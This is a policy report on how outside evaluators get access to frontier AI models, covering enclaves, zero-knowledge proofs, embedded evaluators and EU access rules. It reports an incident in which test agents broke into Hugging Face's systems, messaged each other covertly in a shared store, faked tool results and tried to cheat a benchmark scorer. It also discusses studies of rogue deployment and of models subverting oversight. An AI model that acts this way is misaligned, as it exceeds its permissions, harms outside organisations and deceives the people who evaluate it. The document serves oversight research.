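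### Reading internals inside an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to give evaluators signals from inside the model. Confidential computing would protect the weights. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would provide the signals without revealing raw weights, and a controlled exit channel would limit how much anyone could extract.

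In such a system, an evaluator with a lie-detection probe would send in the probe and the transcripts, and the interface would check that this type of request was permitted. The model and the probe would run inside the enclave. The exit channel would check the scores before releasing them, while the activations, which take up thousands of times more space, would stay inside.

The paper describes three ways to set up the system, each dividing trust differently, so that more developers might accept at least one. Its formal contribution is a threat model, which specifies who might attack the system and how, and an analysis of the remaining risks. These help find weaknesses but don't prove that nothing valuable can leak. According to the paper, the underlying confidential computing is ready for production. The instrumentation interface is still a design that someone has to build and test.

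Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a similar design with the secure-computing company Tinfoil. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the test ran vLLM-Lens inside enclaves on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The design covers reading activations, steering, computing gradients with respect to the input, and tracking which experts handle each token. The test is good evidence that interpretability tools can work in an enclave. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer had to decide whether the protection was strong enough for a secret model. According to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of a November event in Brussels included a proposal for a European pilot, and staff of the EU's AI Office sat on the panel.

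### What a limit on output can stop

The exit channel's simplest defence is a daily limit on data. With 1 TB of weights and a limit of 1 GB a day,

days needed = 1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000

With a limit of 1 GB a day, an evaluator who had 20 days could extract at most 20 GB, or 2% of the weights. A thief could cut the time needed to extract all of them from 1,000 days to 250 by compressing them to a quarter of their size, and to 50 by also using five accounts. The limit should therefore apply to all accounts together and be as low as the evaluator's work allows. At 1 MB a day, a single account would need 1,000,000 days to extract the uncompressed weights.

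A daily limit on how much data an evaluator can export does little to protect valuable information that takes up little space. One gigabyte a day is enough for the last table of LLaMA 65B, which takes up about 524 MB at 2 bytes per weight, or for roughly 250 million tokens of the model's answers, which could be used to train an imitation. A description of the architecture fits on a page. A 100-character prompt that defeats the model's safeguards would use one ten-millionth of the daily allowance, and access to gradients would help an evaluator find one.

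Someone therefore has to check what the results contain, and a developer who reads them may learn what the evaluator was testing. Both sides could instead approve a program that checks the results inside the enclave. *Auditor in a box*, which describes a working prototype of such a system, suggests allowing only yes-or-no questions for sensitive data, so that each run releases a single bit, whatever happens inside. For example, an evaluator could ask every week whether a probe for evaluation awareness fires more often in tests than in real use. This method doesn't allow evaluators to explore an unfamiliar model, because the questions have to be fixed in advance.

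### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. For a language model, it would work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights.
2. The evaluator sends a prompt.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produce it.
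4. The evaluator's software checks the proof without needing the weights.

The proof could also cover a probe's score, which would let the evaluator detect invented activations. The evaluator has to trust the mathematics and the software but not a chip maker. The developer still sees the prompt, though. Tlaie and Farrell also discuss homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data and could in principle hide the prompt as well.

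The main obstacle is speed. According to the AViD summary, producing such proofs has taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the last two years. If a proof took 10,000 times as long as the run, the proof for a one-second run would take nearly three hours.

An evaluator could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a random sample, chosen after the developer has committed to all its answers. If 5% of the answers were false, checking 60 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time:

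1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

### What has run on very large models

On-site work and code run by the developer need no extra computing, so the model's size is not an obstacle. The table covers the other methods.

| Method | Largest model reported | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion weights | About 20%, measured on a 30-billion-weight model |
| Enclave, answers only | GLM-5.1, 744 billion weights | 5–7% |
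| Enclave, with interpretability tool | GLM-5.1, 744 billion weights | 33–38% |
| Enclave, closed model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Under 5%, a figure cited from NVIDIA |
| Zero-knowledge proof | None at this scale | Many orders of magnitude in the past |

The figure of 33–38% leaves out most of the slowdown an evaluator would notice. vLLM normally records the instructions for producing a token and replays them with a single command. The interpretability tool has to switch this off because its own code does not run during a replay. In one set of timings from McCann-Sayles and Verma, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds. With the tool attached, it took 1.567 seconds outside an enclave and 2.168 seconds inside. The enclave added 38%, but the tool and enclave together made the run take almost five times as long. The 20% in the table comes from a test with 1,000 prompts, where the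 processors probably spent more of their time on arithmetic. Keeping the recordings for layers the evaluator isn't studying might recover some of the lost speed. Even without that, running five times slower would be acceptable for most audits.

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) attribute the enclave's own overhead to the encrypted link that every command from the main processor to the graphics processor has to cross. Arithmetic on the graphics processor still runs at full speed. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, sending one command took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, which adds about 9 milliseconds per token if a token needs 500 separate commands.

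The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the software. Verma and Drean measured a slowdown of about 1% with programs tuned for enclaves. With an untuned program, they measured about 30% when the server was busy and more than 100% when it was handling few requests. Fine-tuning a small adapter was about 30% slower. Phala reports losses of 13–22% for ordinary models on the same chip and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models. It also finds that the relative slowdown grows with newer chips, because they speed up everything except the encrypted link. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found a slowdown of less than 1% on an older H100 chip with a 32-billion-weight model and long prompts. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing, but they also reported large slowdowns, which suggests they aren't hiding them.

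Model size is a harder limit for enclaves. GLM-5.1 fitted on one server with eight processors, but the AViD summary describes current confidential computing as generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes and must be spread across many machines. Trask and colleagues say such clusters are their next step. Developers also use chips other than NVIDIA's, and elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.

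### Is it the model that customers use?

Even a careful evaluator could study a different model from the one on sale. The most direct check is to compare hashes of the weights, which Tlaie and Farrell include among their safeguards. The evaluator's enclave and the servers that handle customers each compute a hash of the weights they have loaded, and the evaluator compares the two. The hashes will differ if even one weight is different.

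A developer that serves customers a compressed copy would therefore fail the check even if the copy behaved almost identically to the original. Evaluators would have to inspect each version or accept evidence that two versions are equivalent. The check would also miss a change to the system prompt or the filters unless the hash covered them too.

Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of what it calls provable inference, which would sign each output so that others can trace it to a specific set of weights. According to the AViD summary, current methods are enough to prove which version of a model is running. Such proof would also help developers notice if an insider had tampered with a model.

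Another approach is to log a sample of customers' prompts and answers, rerun the prompts on the inspected weights, and compare the results. The results can differ even when the weights are the same, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Much smaller differences can change which expert handles a token or which word comes next. A prototype presented at the AViD workshop overcomes this problem.

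All of these checks cover only the computers involved in them. A developer could connect the auditor to a verified server while unverified ones handled most customers. *Auditor in a box* points out that proof of what ran in one place does not rule out other systems running elsewhere. It proposes that a person with access to the company's wider systems set up the automatic checks and return periodically to confirm that they are still connected to the real product.

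## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

In 2026 several developers began giving embedded evaluators more access to the company itself. These evaluators belong to another organisation but work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. They can read internal records, question staff and test models that are unavailable outside the company. Few of the known terms of these arrangements mention activations.

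### The four-company pilot

The nonprofit evaluation group METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 to assess whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

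The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. But any company could leave the pilot without announcement before it approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR found. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

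METR had narrower access for its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed largely because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

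### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in test software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could cheat.

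On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions the two sides had agreed on: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

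The investigators' access improved as they worked. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what this set omitted, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators could read the raw chains of thought and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim snippets of reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

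The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the investigators also could not use interpretability tools, because transcripts do not contain activations and recovering them would have required running the saved text through the model again. Activations might have helped most with the questions about reasoning and concealment, where the investigators had to rely on what the agents wrote and did.

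Some of the transcripts were also unreliable. About 7% contained tool results that the agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but could not rule out subtler ones. They had so much text to read that they had to delegate most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

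### The September pledges and the open letter

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that committed the company to embedding evaluators. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators. Separately, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

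More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control, no significant other business with AI companies, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, which may report where they disagree.
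- Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property and public safety.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even in those cases.
- Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

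The signatories include Stephen Casper, whose 2024 paper argued that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. Some signatories run or work for evaluation groups and would benefit from better terms.

The letter does not mention weights or activations, but its last condition covers them indirectly by asking for the same systems, data and tools that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments. Anthropic's staff used activations to measure evaluation awareness before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, so under this condition an evaluator doing comparable work there should get them too. At a company whose own risk assessors read only transcripts, the condition would not require access to activations.

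### The arrangements compared

Anthropic announced its first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day of the letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will direct the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

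The table shows the main terms. A dash marks a point on which the terms are unclear.

| Developer and evaluator | People and time | Models and records | Activations | Publication | Payment from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Not named, possibly included | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | None |
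| Anthropic, SecureBio | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Accenture | – | Comparable to an employee's access, including models in training | Not named | No reporting standards yet | Yes |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Not named | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | – |
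| OpenAI, Goodfire | – | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Yes | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers | – |
| OpenAI, METR | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not named | – | None, under METR's usual policy |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected internal tests | Not named | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |

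METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems the broadest. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes METR's access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provides equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's November assessment showed that the right to redact can matter a great deal.

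The arrangement with Accenture raises more doubt about independence. Anthropic is paying for the work, although Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The open letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings, so a fixed fee would meet that condition. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and any significant other business it has with Anthropic would matter under the first condition. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. By comparison, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates* page.

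### Which arrangements include interpretability

Goodfire's arrangement is the only one whose terms clearly include access to model internals. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its own software to analyse model internals. The main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

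This work could make OpenAI's models safer. If Goodfire finds early in training that a model has learned to deceive its graders, OpenAI can respond even if the public never hears about it. But the arrangement does little to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, so it has less reason to publish a full account of the problems it finds.

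METR may have access to activations at Anthropic, since Anthropic's own staff use them in assessing risk. But employee-like access does not guarantee access to activations, because companies also restrict what their employees can see. Even with permission, METR would need time to validate the tools and people who know them.

The omission is more surprising in the terms for Apollo Research's study, because Apollo has argued publicly for white-box access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The resources OpenAI lists for the first stage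 include "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which might include interpretability tools, though OpenAI doesn't specify this.

Activations would be most useful for the last claim. With raw chains of thought, Apollo can test whether OpenAI's monitors detect a plan that a model has written down. If the model does not write its plan down, the text may contain no sign of it, as with most of Mythos Preview's awareness that it was being tested.

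According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They can use some of their own tools on the available models. The access they list includes transcripts and documents for OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given activity is safe enough, but not activations. Accenture's planned work covers testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, also with no mention of internals. The omission may matter less for SecureBio, because an evaluator can learn a lot about whether a model gives dangerous biological help by questioning a version without safeguards.

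### What evaluators ask for first

In its October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments, METR asks mainly for transcripts, sampling from checkpoints, and a high volume of queries. Its arrangement with OpenAI emphasizes similar access. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It can sample from relevant checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and see what OpenAI's monitors recorded. METR would set its own priorities within these limits.

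The Hugging Face investigation shows why query volume matters. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million each, reading them all once would take 6.5 billion tokens. That would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the investigators' first limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and 16 minutes at their final limit of 400 million. At the final limit, they could revise a question and search the whole set again many times a day. Storing activations from one layer of width 8,192 for the same text would take about 106 TB.

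Checkpoints help evaluators find when a behaviour began. Suppose a model never cheats on a set of tasks 40% of the way through training but cheats on a third of them at 60%. The evaluators can then focus on what the developer rewarded between those points. To make this comparison, they only need to send the same prompts to both checkpoints, which requires no access to activations.

METR's priorities therefore seem reasonable for questions about what agents did and how often. They are also consistent with the auditing experiments, where good prompting tools often did as well as tools that read activations. But METR's priorities are weak evidence that activations have little value. METR specialises in testing agents, and an evaluator may ask first for what it already knows how to use or thinks a company will grant. Apollo requested activations because of its work on evaluation awareness, a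 problem that more transcripts would not resolve.

In the Hugging Face case, the investigators lacked ordinary query access to the main model, which is more basic than access to its activations. With query access, they could have recreated parts of the incident, changed the instructions and seen whether the agents still joined the attack. Developers could help future investigations by preserving a secure, usable copy of any model involved in a serious incident.

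Hugging Face is in early discussions about evaluating Anthropic's models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. A test is hard to repeat if only six people can run it and the model later becomes unavailable.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most extensive published assessment from inside a company, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. The work had little to do with interpretability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount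 and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered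 this very uncertain.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a notice at the top of the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

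Anthropic's reason is plausible. If it has found a way to speed up its research, publishing the details could help its rivals do the same, adding to the danger that the assessment was meant to examine. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second group with access to the same evidence might reach a different conclusion, which is a good argument for the open letter's condition that companies embed several evaluators.

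The access did let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was consistent with all this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup.

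In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR could mainly say that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that other evidence supported the same conclusion. By November, it could produce its own estimate from internal data. Outside-the-box information was far more useful for this purpose than activations would have been.

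### Does OpenAI's pilot keep the promise?

Critics say OpenAI's pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's own announcement describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's, which supports the criticism. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

The critics object especially to the restrictions on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter employees who fear the company's reaction. Von Arx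 argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who has never heard of a failed experiment, for instance, will not know to ask for its records.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistaken guess as fact, but it gives OpenAI considerable influence over which uncomfortable remarks reach the public.

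Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, which nobody forced OpenAI to run, and thinks the company chose credible partners. He objects that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access, but worries that OpenAI is retreating from that promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen to suit the most important safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Its approach follows the principles it published in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*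 (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which several assessors examine different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. OpenAI proposed grey-box access for tests of safeguards. The principles also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An internal messaging system contains personal matters and trade secrets irrelevant to an assessment, and attackers can target evaluators too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic also cites commercial secrets and information useful to malicious actors, but it shows evaluators a great deal and restricts what they can publish. OpenAI restricts both what evaluators can see and what they can publish. This lowers the risk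 of a leak, but evaluators who see only what is relevant to an agreed claim are less likely to discover that they should be examining a different one.

The restrictions on publication are also broader than the open letter allows. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", and Anthropic had a similarly broad right over METR's November assessment. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to test. However, it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there. It also plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

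## What laws and codes require developers to open

Developers set the terms of the arrangements described so far and can change them. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to give it access to a model, including the weights, and to fine developers that refuse. The main state laws in the US require developers to publish and report information about their models but do not require them to give anyone access to the models.

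### Access by order in the EU

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly large-scale harms from the most capable models. It can also evaluate a model to check whether the developer is following the act, when the developer's own information is not enough to tell. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, it may request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights, activations or gradients.

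The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go further. They list model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. The access can extend to everything the developer's employees have. The regulation does not name activations or gradients, but activations are part of a running model's state, so the natural reading covers both probes and steering. A company might reply that "system state" means only things like memory and tool settings, but this would not help much if the Commission also had the weights, because the Commission could then compute activations and gradients itself. The company's better argument would be that access must suit the evaluation's purpose, and that a given evaluation does not need the weights.

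Other terms address practical problems that outside evaluators have faced. The Commission can make a developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can also set minimum access speeds, and the developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluators' work.

Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fine. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

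Few people have the skills that using these powers on a model's internals would require. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule does not exclude METR or Apollo Research, but their work inside the companies could count against them. The Commission may have to choose between evaluators who know the models well and evaluators who are independent of the developers.

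### The first investigations

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August. By October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

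On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports. It had therefore not yet ordered either company to open a model. The information requests have force of their own, since a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

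It is unclear how far the act applies to a company's own testing. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned this. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission would have the least power over unreleased models, which outsiders also have the fewest other ways to examine. An order might also come too late, because the developer may already have taken the model out of use, as OpenAI said it did after the Hugging Face attack.

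### Which evaluators the Code of Practice covers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. There is no separate fine for breaking the code, but a company that breaks it may also be breaking the act.

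The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), does cover model internals. Under Appendix 3.4, "model evaluation teams" are to get adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This covers external evaluators as well as the developer's own staff, because Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model and to give them access, information and time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". Without Appendix 3.5, the wording could be read as covering only staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives the same interpretation of the two appendices.

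Measure 3.5 of the Code covers a different group of outside evaluators, who study a model after its release. They get free access to the model, its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards, but the measure does not mention activations or gradients.

| | Article 92 and its detailed rules | Code, Appendix 3.5 | Code, Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
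| Who gets access | The Commission and experts it appoints | Qualified independent evaluators the company engages | Independent evaluators the company selects by published criteria |
| When | By the deadline in the Commission's decision | During the full risk assessment | After release |
| Activations and gradients | Not named, probably covered | Named, "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Weights | Named | Not named | Download is one possible form of access |
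| If the company refuses | Fine | No fine under the Code itself | No fine under the Code itself |

Appendix 3.5 lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed. The second is when the company searched early but could not find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

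### What counts as appropriate access

The words "as appropriate" are open to interpretation. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It also says that a list after "including" is a minimum. An evaluator could therefore claim activations as part of that minimum, while a company could reply that they aren't necessary because its evaluators can do the job without them. The Code also tells companies to consider the security risks of deeper access.

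Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the three standards in the glossary. They treat AL1 as best practice and the least a signatory must provide, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3, the only level with activations and gradients, as "more innovative". They say that meeting one of the first two standards does not guarantee compliance. They suggest AL3 for models that show a large jump in abilities or whose release decision depends on the evaluation.

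This mapping is useful but probably too generous to the companies. Charnock and colleagues place white-box access beyond the state of the art because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. But the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and researchers routinely use activations from open-weight models. A standard based on what companies have granted also lets them lower it by granting less. For example, part of the evidence for AL2 is that OpenAI returned log-probabilities in 2023, but its newest models no longer return them to ordinary customers.

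Evaluators have a better argument under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which requires at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. If a developer reads activations to find out whether its model recognises a test, it can hardly argue that an outsider assessing the same risk doesn't need them. This argument doesn't work for every kind of deception. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed hidden abilities better than probes did, so a company could reasonably offer fine-tuning instead of access to activations.

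Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office a report describing the access they gave to their internal and external evaluators. If only the internal team had access to activations, the office can ask why. The public may not learn of the difference, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Disclosure laws and pledges in the United States

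| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access to a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Binding since 1 January 2026 | No one | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed; binding from 1 January 2027 | No one | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), federal | Proposed in July 2026 | No one unless it becomes law | None unless it becomes law |
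| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Auditors or evaluators the company brings in | None |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | The federal government, before release | None |

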